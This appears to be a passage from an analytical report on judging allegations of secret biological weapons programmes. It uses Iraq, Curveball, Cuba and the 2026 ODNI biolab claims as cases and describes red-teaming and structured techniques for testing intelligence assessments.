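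The dates of Iraq's admissions matter because people often credit them to a defector. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the sequence:

- On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them in weapons.
- On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan.
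- On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.
- On 20 August the inspectors took possession of a large store of documents.

The import records and the questioning had therefore exposed the programme's existence before Kamel defected. His defection prompted Iraq to admit that it had filled weapons, apparently because officials expected him to reveal it. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

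Iraq's destruction of the weapons was much harder to confirm. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991 on an oral order, but none of its officials could give the exact date. In a later report, the United Nations (1999) told the Security Council that inspectors still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration, or even work out how much it had made and destroyed. The inspectors had left Iraq by then, so nobody could resolve the discrepancies there.

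### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, American intelligence agencies had no direct evidence in early 2002 that Iraq still held biological or chemical weapons, though they thought some stocks could remain. In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons. They also judged that most parts of its biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

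The change rested mainly on the statements of an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom the Americans code-named Curveball. He had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making agents in mobile laboratories. That service passed on his statements but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to find out whether he was reliable. Three other people had each supplied one report on mobile facilities. The agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate.

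Some invented likelihood ratios illustrate the effect of these sources. Suppose an analyst starts at 50%, gives Curveball a ratio of 4 and gives each of the other three sources a ratio of 2. The odds become 32 to 1, or 97%. If the analyst removes the known fabricator and sets Curveball's ratio at 1 until someone can question him, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. An analyst who started at 10% and made the same two corrections would reach only 31%. In October 2002, therefore, even a suspicious reader could conclude about "probably" at most from these sources.

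There were warnings about Curveball before the estimate. The service that handled him called him "out of control" in 2001, and another foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Secretary of State Colin Powell did not know of the doubts about Curveball when he used his claims in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

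Mistaken confirmation continued after the invasion. In spring 2003 coalition troops found two trailers, which the CIA described as probable mobile production plants. Curveball recognised parts of them in photographs. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. An internal CIA memorandum of December 2002 had also claimed that American contractors had copied Curveball's design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the historian Milton Leitenberg found that nobody had built such a copy and that apparently only drawings existed.

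Investigators discredited Curveball's story by checking ordinary records. He said he had joined a secret programme at his workplace in 1995, but his supervisors said he had lost his job that year. He also claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It thought he had probably lied to get asylum.

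Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's work, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of biological and chemical weapons after the 1991 war. The group found no direct evidence of work on biological weapons for military purposes after 1996, but thought Iraq could have restarted an elementary programme within weeks or months. The agencies had therefore been much closer to the truth about Iraq's capability than about its activity.

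The US commission that investigated the failure in 2005 criticised the handling of Curveball but put most of the blame on the analysts' assumptions. The analysts had good reason to start from Iraq's record of making and hiding weapons. Over time they became so sure of this assumption that they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons. When searches found nothing, they took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

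The commission also found that errors had spread from one subject to another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq had few chemical weapons left, but changed their minds because of Curveball's claims about biological weapons. Agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who didn't know this mistook the increase in images for an increase in Iraqi activity. Anyone who counts papers or tenders can make the same mistake after adding a new database.

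### Cuba

On 6 May 2002 US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control John Bolton said the United States believed Cuba had "at least a limited, offensive biological warfare research and development effort." Brugger (2002), in *Says Cuba Has Limited Germ Weapons Effort*, reported that Bolton introduced the charge by describing Cuba's well-developed biomedical industry and the suspicions of analysts and defectors. According to the Arms Control Association, Bolton's first draft had gone further and accused Cuba of having a weapons "program". He clashed with a State Department analyst, Christian Westermann, over the wording.

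Officials then had to explain the difference between an "effort" and a "program". Carl Ford, the head of the department's intelligence bureau, told the Senate that a programme was something "far more substantial" than the evidence showed. He said a programme had "classic signatures", which the agencies had worked out by studying the Soviet Union and Russia. Those signatures came from one enormous programme and are a poor guide to a small one. In *Cuba BW "Program" Redux*, Lewis doubted that "effort" had any clear meaning, since by Ford's account it covered everything between a smoking gun and a bogus claim.

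The public evidence was mostly about capacity. *New Assessment of Cuban BW Effort* quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency as writing in 1998 that Cuba's facilities and expertise "could support" at least the research stage of an offensive programme. That description would fit any country with a good vaccine industry. The government never published its other evidence, which reportedly included interviews with Cubans and records of biotechnology sales to Iran.

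By 2005 the official position was weaker. The Global Policy Forum quotes a government report as saying that intelligence experts "unanimously held that it was unclear" whether Cuba had an active effort or had ever had one. Policymakers still maintained in the report that the earlier accusation "remains correct", according to *US changes position on Cuba's weapons*, a newspaper story reposted by the Cuba Solidarity Campaign. The experts' statement is the better guide to the evidence. Cuba has always denied the charge and is not among the four states in the State Department's 2025 findings. The case is only a probable false alarm, because nobody has shown that Cuba had no programme.

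### How each group of indicators did

The table applies the four groups of indicators to what outsiders knew at the date shown. For Iraq in 1995, it tests whether the indicators pointed to the programme that existed before 1991.

| Group | Soviet Union, March 1980 | Iraq, April 1995 | Iraq, October 2002 | Cuba, May 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Weak hit: growing biology sector, apparently civilian | Miss: limited civilian biotechnology | False alarm: dual-use plants | Probable false alarm: strong biomedical industry |
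| Military direction | Hit at Compound 19, miss at the civilian institutes | Hit: military research that Iraq admitted | No reliable evidence | No public evidence |
| Secrecy and inconsistency | Hit: quarantine and the meat story | Hit: imports and changing accounts | False alarm: missing records of destruction | No public evidence |
| Weapons-specific activity | Hit: the outbreak, though its cause was disputed | Partial hit: imports that implied production | False alarm: mobile laboratories | Unproven: unpublished reports |

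Secrecy and inconsistency appeared in both cases with a programme and in one of the two without, if Cuba counts as having none. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2, at the bottom of the moderate range. This figure is only a rough check, because adding one more state without a programme would raise it to 3 if the indicator were absent there, or lower it to 1.5 if it were present.

Weapons-specific activity did no better than secrecy, although the earlier table rates it as strong, because analysts in 2002 treated a report of a production line as if the line had been confirmed. Suppose a witness would come forward with such a report in 40% of states that have a programme, and someone would invent one to gain asylum or money in 10% of states that don't. The report would then have a ratio of 4, even though a confirmed production line would be much stronger evidence. Weapons-specific activity should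 be rated strong only once someone has verified it, and an unchecked report should be rated moderate at most.

### Capacity, witnesses and earlier mistakes

One of the three lessons analysts often draw from these cases is that capacity is a poor guide to intent, and the cases support it well. Iraq built weapons with a limited biotechnology industry, while nobody has established that Cuba, which had a strong one, built any. Capacity is also a poor guide to which sites are involved in weapons work. In October 1995 UN inspectors were monitoring 79 sites in Iraq with relevant equipment or skills, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. They knew of only five, about 6%, that had played a significant part in the weapons programme.

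Iraq's growth medium is a partial exception, because the inspectors compared what Iraq had bought with what it needed. A similar comparison might work today for a production plant whose output far exceeds demand for its product. The comparison would be much harder to make for a biological design tool, because nobody can say how many protein designs a country needs.

Human sources decided these cases less often than is commonly claimed, and only when the people listening were ready to believe them. Pasechnik revealed a network that satellites had not identified, and Curveball described one that did not exist. But import records had forced Iraq's first admission before Kamel defected, and maps of the victims' locations did most to settle the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Before the 2003 war, several Iraqi sources also said that the country had no banned weapons, but American officers dismissed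 this as disinformation.

Officials could have recognised at the time that Pasechnik was a more reliable source than Curveball. Pasechnik had run one of the institutes he described, and British officials could question him themselves, while the Americans could not question Curveball. Satellite images confirmed some of the buildings Curveball described, but that showed only that he knew the places, and the wall contradicted his account of what happened at one of them.

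The cases also suggest that one error can influence the next judgement. American agencies underestimated Iraq's programme before 1991, and discovering this made them readier to believe the worst in 2002. An unsubstantiated accusation can also make people doubt later ones. In the early 1980s the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson and other investigators found the charge unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think that this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the same agencies' claims on Sverdlovsk, which were correct. After the error over Iraq in 2002, analysts may be too slow to believe good evidence about another country.

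### Limits of the test

Four cases are too few to measure anything precisely, and they are a biased sample because all four became famous through an accusation. The table leaves out the many countries that have vaccine plants and military doctors but have not been accused. Including them would show how often the weaker indicators are present in innocent states.

Hindsight also affects which facts go into the test. A historian reading the papers of 2002 now notices the wall because the outcome is known, but at the time it was one detail among thousands. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking someone who doesn't know the case to rate the evidence with the names and dates removed, though Sverdlovsk and Curveball would be hard to disguise from a specialist.

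None of the cases involved modern AI, either in the weapons work or in the monitoring. Kathleen Vogel warns in her Centrum Balticum article that AI-based threat assessments are only as good as the data they use. In 2002 analysts often could not tell from the text of CIA reports whether several came from the same person. An AI system processing Curveball's nearly 100 reports on mobile laboratories could have treated them as strong corroboration.

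The closest parallel to AI in past weapons work is genetic engineering, which was new when Soviet scientists began using it to develop agents in the 1970s. In a public report of 1986, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that the Soviet Union was rapidly bringing new biotechnology into its weapons programme, but Western governments did not know how large that programme was until Pasechnik told them in 1989.

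## Red-teaming the assessment

An assessment can be wrong even when every fact in it is accurate, because it may rest on a false assumption that nobody on the team questioned. A red team looks for such errors by arguing against the assessment or testing it, ideally before anyone acts on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team from a red cell, which plays the part of an adversary. A red cell might write the reply that an accused government would give, while a red team would check whether the accusation is well founded.

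The ministry uses the intelligence on Iraqi weapons to argue for red-teaming. Britain's official inquiry found that the government had presented that intelligence with unjustified certainty, and the ministry argues that a red team could have produced a sounder analysis. It concedes that formal red teams take time to set up and that organisations often lack the staff for them, so it makes sense to save the full exercise for the most important judgements.

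### Running the exercise

Marchio's *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) describes how American intelligence managers argued over how to organise such challenges after they failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, a senior official on the staff that coordinated the agencies, proposed a formal challenge for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that the director of central intelligence, William Colby, acted on the proposal. Wilson's conditions are still sensible, and an accusation that a state has a secret biological weapons programme would meet all three.

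Suppose analysts have drafted the 50% judgement from the earlier example, in which an army pays for toxin research, the state's declarations omit a military laboratory and a newspaper reports secrecy there. Five people would be enough to challenge it:

- a microbiologist who has worked in vaccine production or biological defence
- a specialist who reads the country's language
- a statistician
- someone experienced in judging the reliability of sources
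- an outsider with no previous opinion on the country

The red team includes an outsider for the sake of a different perspective. Richard Shryock, who led several American reviews of intelligence failures, said in 1974 that this was a challenger's main value, more than wider knowledge. But a team of only outsiders would struggle here, because they might not know what equipment an ordinary vaccine plant needs.

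The red team should see everything the drafters saw, including the reports they rejected and the origin of each source. Before reading the draft, each member should review this material and separately write down a probability that the state is doing weapons work. Otherwise the draft's conclusion will influence how they read the evidence.

Managers in the 1970s disagreed about whether to bring in a challenger before writing starts or once a draft exists. There is a good case for both, because a short early meeting can correct a badly framed question while that is still easy, but only a finished draft can be tested line by line.

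| Stage | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Drafters and red team | One agreed question and a list of possible explanations |
| Blind reading | Red team | Separate probabilities, recorded before anyone sees the draft |
| Challenge | Red team | Written objections, each tied to a particular judgement |
| Reply | Lead drafter | A written answer to every objection |
| Decision | Senior official | A revised draft, with unresolved objections attached |
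| Later review | Someone from neither group | A comparison with whatever has since come to light |

In 1974, one official asked what anyone could do with a devil's advocate's conclusion except "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it". The red team can avoid this problem by stating how far each objection would move the probability and what evidence would settle it. For example, instead of "The sourcing is thin", it could write "The newspaper may have relied on the declarations, which would reduce the probability from 50% to 33%, so ask the reporter", which gives the drafters something to do.

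The lead drafter should have to answer each objection by accepting it, rejecting it with a reason, or explaining what further evidence the team will seek. Wilson wanted both the responsible officer and the advocate to report in writing when a mistake could do very serious damage. The red team shouldn't rewrite the draft, because it would then have its own text to defend.

### Conditions for independence

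A red team can't be independent if the drafters' manager decides its members' promotions, so its head should report to someone above both groups. In Britain, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge advises the defence secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023). This protects the office from the officials whose work it tests, but less from a minister who already wants a particular answer.

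Who sits on the red team matters as much as whom it reports to. Neither the drafters nor the official who requested the exercise should choose the whole team. Members should declare what they have written about the country, and some should be replaced for each exercise, because a permanent team develops its own habits. The team's question should not change once work has started, and the team should keep its findings private until the drafters have replied.

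Most importantly, the team must be free to conclude that a threat is smaller than the draft suggests, as well as larger. The American commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq wanted contrarian groups to be "licensed to be troublesome", but said they should not argue only for a harder line.

A small think tank can't assemble five specialists for every paper. It could still send its evidence, without the conclusion, to two people at a rival institute and publish their objections with its reply.

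### Checking assumptions

Checking key assumptions is the simplest of the common techniques. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 textbook, describes a version in which a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions behind a judgement, criticises them, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and then revises the list.

One assumption in the 50% example is that a government doing only defensive work would declare the laboratory. The group would probably mark this as uncertain, because some governments keep defensive work secret. Another is that the laboratory still belongs to the army, which a recent company register or job advertisement might settle.

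Listing assumptions and marking which ones are supported tends to fail when everyone shares the most important assumption, because nobody thinks to list it. A group can also mark an assumption as supported because it was repeated in several earlier reports. Asking for the oldest document behind each supported assumption helps catch this second error.

### Comparing explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) takes more work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already favour. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations and rank the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies first. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence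 and list what to watch for next. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial subjects because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgement.

The table applies it to the same example.

| Evidence | Weapons programme | Defensive programme only | No military biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army pays for toxin research | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
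| Declarations omit a military laboratory | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A newspaper reports secrecy there | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Inconsistencies | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Counting inconsistencies rules out an explanation that nobody was proposing and leaves the defensive and weapons explanations tied. It also doesn't account for how common each explanation is. If ten states had only a defensive programme for every one with a weapons programme, the defensive explanation would start out ten times as likely, but the count would still show a tie. An analyst could break the tie by estimating how much more often states with weapons programmes omit such laboratories, but that would require likelihood ratios.

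### Devil's advocates

*A Tradecraft Primer*, the US government's 2009 guide to analytic techniques, describes devil's advocacy as challenging a strongly held view by building the best possible case for another explanation. The advocate would write the strongest innocent account of the same evidence if a draft accuses a state of weapons work, or the strongest case for concern if the draft is reassuring.

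Officials interviewed in 1974 thought the role of devil's advocate was artificial. They said that advocates drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

Some experimental evidence supports their doubts. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review, cites a 2001 study by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, which found that a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and can leave them more confident in their original view. People may feel they have done their duty once they have heard an objection and dismissed it. Someone who really disagrees seems to work better than someone assigned to disagree.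 Other reviews of the research rate devil's advocacy more favorably, so the technique isn't worthless, but a manager who knows of a sincere dissenter should ask that person first.

### A competing team and the 1976 exercise

Managers can also give a second team the same question and evidence and compare the two answers. This takes the most work, because both teams have to do the whole job. It can also turn into a contest in which each team defends its own conclusion.

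The best-known case began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of advisers from outside the agencies, asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. The board was worried about the Soviet threat, and political opposition to détente, the easing of tensions with Moscow, was growing. CIA director William Colby put the request off. The board renewed it in spring 1976, and Colby's successor, George H.W. Bush, agreed.

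Three pairs of teams took part. The A Teams were agency analysts already updating the official estimate. Bush and a committee of the board chose the B Teams. The two B Teams that studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with their counterparts and attracted no publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Marchio calls its report a "lengthy polemic" intended to discredit the A Team. Somebody soon leaked the report, which gave opponents of détente another argument.

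Pipes's team, the one most people now mean by "Team B", did not meet several of the conditions for independence. The board that wanted a challenge to the official estimate helped choose the team's members. The subject moved from a military question to the much broader one of what Soviet leaders wanted. Nobody set up a matching team to argue that the estimate was too alarming, so the exercise could push it only toward greater alarm.

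The other two B Teams are a useful comparison because the same people chose them in the same year. Their questions were narrower and more technical, which probably made disagreements easier to settle with evidence. A competing team on AI-enabled biotechnology would have a better chance of determining, for example, whether a particular plant's capacity exceeds the demand for its product than what China wants from biology. If officials need an answer about intent, they should appoint one team to argue for greater concern and another to argue for less.

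Heuer remembered the 1976 exercise as "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries" and regretted that American training courses still used its name for structured debate.

### Imagining that the judgement was wrong

In a premortem, the chair asks the group to imagine that two years have passed and their judgement has turned out to be wrong. Working alone, each person writes down the most likely reason. The group then combines the lists and chooses a few reasons to investigate before it publishes. People can voice doubts more easily because the chair has asked everyone for them.

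A team that concluded a state had a weapons programme might explain how it was wrong by writing that the laboratory made antidotes, that two sources were really one, or that an official left the site out of the declarations by mistake. A team that found no programme might write that it watched the military sites while the work went on in a civilian institute, as happened with the Soviet Union. It's worth writing both explanations even when the group feels sure which error is more likely.

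Premortems often produce vivid stories that nobody follows up on. The chair can limit this by asking for one consequence of each story that can be checked. For example, if the laboratory made antidotes, there may be patents, clinical trials or orders from army hospitals.

### What happened when analysts used the techniques

Intelligence agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and there have been few good tests of them. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the most informative, with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it. The other half used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards.

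Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also knew 12 of the man's characteristics, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. If the characteristics were independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population. The largest tribe came next at 31%.

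| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

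Some totals are below 25 because the researchers couldn't score every answer.

ACH therefore improved some of the analysts' habits but not their answers. Those who used it paid more attention to which facts were informative, but most ignored the population shares, which are not part of the method. Only five followed the rule to rely on inconsistent evidence alone. The other 20 were arguably right not to, because evidence that supports an explanation is also useful. The last row of the table undermines Heuer's point about leaving a record, since a matrix doesn't help a reviewer much if the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

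The same 50 people also gave a percentage for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. On average, each figure was off by 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with about 33 for random numbers. The five-point difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that ACH helped.

Simple arithmetic helped more than the training did. When the researchers adjusted each person's figures to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging random numbers also reduces error, so part of this gain is mechanical. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. Averaging just two or three people's figures achieved most of the reduction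 in error, so even a small red team can benefit if its members write down their figures separately.

The task was much tidier than real intelligence work, with exact percentages, no deception and only four possible answers. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to do better on a hard one. That's reasonable for accuracy, but because the analysts worked alone, the experiment couldn't show whether a shared matrix helps a group find where its members disagree.

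Analysts may also be less prone than expected to confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to correct. When 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets chose between two explanations in a set of exercises, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

There is better evidence for training people in probability. In the forecasting tournaments described in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Those forecasters could eventually find out whether they had been right, while an analyst of a secret programme may wait decades. Still, the training is so short that a red team could reasonably do it before spending half a day on ACH.

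### Removing the country's name

General techniques don't address the temptations particular to this subject, such as reading the same fact differently depending on the country. To test for this, someone outside the red team replaces the names of countries, cities, institutes and people in the file with neutral labels. One group of readers then rates the disguised version and another rates the original.

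Suppose readers who know the country give an undeclared laboratory a likelihood ratio of 3, and readers who don't give it 1.5. Starting from a 10% probability of weapons work, the laboratory would raise the estimate to 25% for the first group and 14% for the second. The red team would then ask what the first group knew about the country that justified doubling the ratio.

A country's record is evidence, and a state that once had a secret programme deserves more suspicion than one that never did. But the record belongs in the starting probability, where it counts once. An analyst who also uses it to inflate the likelihood ratio for every later observation counts the same history repeatedly.

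A specialist, or an AI model that has read the same reports, may still recognise the country. At the end, the organisers should ask every reader to guess the country, and they should separately analyse the assessments of those who guess correctly. They should also keep enough detail in the file for readers to interpret it. For instance, the size of a country's drug industry affects whether a large fermentation plant is surprising.

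An easier version leaves the file unchanged and asks readers how they would judge it if it described an ally. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a similar instruction in 1984, asking people to imagine how they would react if the same evidence had pointed the other way. According to Dhami and colleagues, this made people less inclined to dismiss evidence against their own view.

### Trying the indicators on one's own side

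A red team can also prepare a file on an American or allied biodefence laboratory, using only the kinds of sources available for the foreign laboratory. An American team might choose Fort Detrick and leave out everything it knows from official access. Readers then score both files with the same table of indicators.

If the foreign site shows nine indicators and the American one shows seven of them, those seven do little to distinguish weapons work from defence. The case for weapons work then has to rest on the other two, much as the earlier comparison of Sergiyev Posad with Fort Detrick depended on the missing declarations.

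The test assumes that the comparison laboratory is defensive, which a critic in Moscow or Beijing would dispute. Using laboratories from several countries makes the result depend less on that assumption. The team should choose these laboratories before it scores anything, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the ones that make the foreign site look worst.

### Withdrawing the strongest item

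A judgement should hold up if one piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, unless the report has warned readers that the judgement depends on it. The red team can check this by removing each piece of evidence in turn. The table does this for the 50% example, with a starting probability of 10%.

| Evidence removed | Remaining ratios | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 3 × 2 | 50% |
| Army funding | 3 × 2 | 40% |
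| Newspaper report | 1.5 × 3 | 33% |
| Omission from the declarations | 1.5 × 2 | 25% |
| Omission and newspaper report | 1.5 | 14% |

The last row applies if the reporter learned of the secrecy only from the declarations. An error about what the declarations contained would then remove both pieces of evidence, and the estimate would fall to 14% instead of 25%. A red team should therefore group evidence by origin before withdrawing any of it.

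### Adding harmless files

The red team can measure false alarms by mixing invented files about innocent institutes with the real ones. Each would describe a plausible vaccine plant, veterinary laboratory or university department, including a few details that might look odd, such as a military grant or a gap in its publication record. The analysts would know that some files are invented, but not which ones.

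Suppose analysts flag 6 of 20 harmless files, a false-alarm rate of 30%, and 8 of 10 disguised files from past weapons programmes, a detection rate of 80%. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which would raise a 10% probability of weapons work only to about 23%. With just 20 harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%, but most offices that flag foreign institutes have no estimate at all.

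Files of past programmes are scarce and easy for experts to recognise. Invented files could end up in a real database as evidence, so each should carry a hidden identifier, and the organisers should delete them all afterwards.

The same method can test an AI model that a team wants to use as a critic. The team inserts known errors into a sound draft, such as a source counted twice or a funding goal reported as spending. It then counts how many of the errors the model finds and how many correct passages it flags. Both counts matter because a model that flags everything will find all the errors but waste the drafters' time.

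### Planted and withheld evidence

Other governments may want analysts to reach the wrong answer. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could help states produce false public-health data to obscure an outbreak's origin or raise a false alarm. They add that a state could use fabricated evidence to accuse a rival of breaking the BWC. They recommend simulations in which teams play different sides.

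A red team can estimate how much deception would matter without planning how to carry it out. Suppose a leaked document about weapons plans would surface in 20% of cases where a programme exists and, through honest error, in 2% of cases where none does. The document is then 10 times as likely to surface if a programme exists. If a hostile government would forge such a document in a further 8% of cases either way, the figures become 28% and 10%, and the ratio falls to 2.8. A modest chance of forgery therefore removes most of a dramatic document's value as evidence, particularly if it reached analysts through a government that has a reason to want the accusation.

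Withheld evidence likewise makes an empty search less reassuring. Suppose 60% of weapons programmes and 10% of innocent states would leave a suspicious purchasing record. Finding no such record would lower the probability of a weapons programme from 50% to 31%. If the government could hide half of the suspicious records left by weapons programmes, finding none would lower the probability only to 44%.

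The risk in this test is that deception can explain away any evidence, even the wall that contradicted Curveball's account. Anyone who proposes deception should therefore say who would have carried it out, what other traces it would have left and what finding would count against it. If no finding would count against it, the red team should leave it out of the calculation.

### The June 2026 claims about laboratories abroad

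The American allegations of June 2026 about a secret network of laboratories are a good case for these tests, because officials published evidence alongside the claims. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) says that the laboratories were in more than 30 countries and that powerful people had covered up their existence. It says some of the work included "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, but it doesn't accuse anyone of making weapons.

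The slides come closer to suggesting weapons work. ODNI (2026) approved them for release on 23 April, seven weeks before the announcement. They use "BW", the usual abbreviation for biological weapons or warfare, in phrases such as "Repository of BW and disease causing pathogens". The list of pathogens includes anthrax, plague and Ebola, but also tuberculosis and two diseases of farm animals. Another slide is titled "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry". A largely blacked-out page mentions a Russian accusation of weapons work in a basement laboratory.

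One slide lists costs totaling about $9.3 million for four Ukrainian laboratories. Fox News reported the same pathogens and costs. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that the revelation "lends credence to Russia's longstanding claims" about American-backed biological research abroad.

The slides support only some of the steps towards that conclusion. They are reasonable evidence that the United States paid for laboratories and trained Ukrainian scientists to work safely with dangerous microbes, but they don't identify which laboratory held which pathogen. Their legible text describes no gain-of-function experiment. The closest item is a payment to study the genome of bird flu and other viruses, which can be done without altering them. The slide on costs also weakens the claim of a cover-up, because it cites the Ukraine Embassy website for the status of two laboratories'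 permits.

Critics made some of these points at the time. Pandora Report argued that nothing in the release substantiated the allegations, and it traced some of the figures to American budget data and a contractor's work. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger".

The most useful test here is to remove the countries' names. The disguised file would describe how Country A spent about $9.3 million on four laboratories in Country B, two of them described as diagnostic and one as veterinary. Country A also trained local scientists in containment, and Country B still stored pathogens from an old weapons programme. Most readers would probably assume the aim was disease control or securing those pathogens. The organisers should then tell them that Country A is China. Any reader who then becomes alarmed should have to explain why, since an American-funded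 laboratory and a Chinese-funded one with the same features should get the same likelihood ratio.

A red team could test the list of pathogens as evidence by including files from harmless laboratories. A national public-health laboratory may well handle anthrax, tuberculosis and bird flu, so an analyst who flags the Ukrainian list would flag many ordinary laboratories too. The red team could also remove evidence by source. Without the two slides from the Russian briefing, only the draft memo and the faulty map remain.

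ODNI had a more reasonable concern about safety, since Russian forces could damage or seize a Ukrainian laboratory that holds dangerous microbes. That risk doesn't depend on the laboratory's purpose. The office also ordered the agencies to collect more intelligence on these laboratories and said that new details were already arriving. Anyone who later finds a rise in reports about them should check how much of it resulted from that order. In 2002, analysts mistook extra satellite coverage of Iraq for extra activity there.

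## Reporting the assessment and the cost of getting it wrong

A sound assessment can still mislead if it is badly worded. Busy officials may read only the summary, and journalists will shorten it further. The opening lines should therefore cover how likely the finding is, how good the evidence is and what else could explain it.

### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies follow a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives each probability term a range:

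| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, while confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a secret weapons programme a 50% chance of existing, but with low confidence, because a single new document could move the estimate to 20% or 80%.

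Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely". The 2002 estimate on Iraq's biological weapons gave a confidence level but no probability, so the claim read as a fact.

A finding on the earlier example, in which an army pays for toxin research, might read:

> It is unlikely (about one chance in three) that the state has a biological weapons programme. We have low confidence in this judgement. The army pays for toxin research, the state's declarations omit a military laboratory, and a newspaper reports secrecy there, but it may have relied on the declarations. We have no information from inside the laboratory. A secret defensive programme would explain all three observations. A reliable witness to weapons work would raise the probability, and evidence that the laboratory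 makes antidotes would lower it.

The number is important because some readers would find "unlikely" reassuring, though a one-in-three chance of a weapons programme is serious. If the reporter turned out to have an independent witness, the estimate could rise as high as 50%, and the wording would have to change from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

### "Probably is capable of using"

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. Department of State wrote that China "probably is capable of using" public AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". It later repeated that China was using AI for suspected bioweapons research, then quoted the department's sentence as though it were an additional claim.

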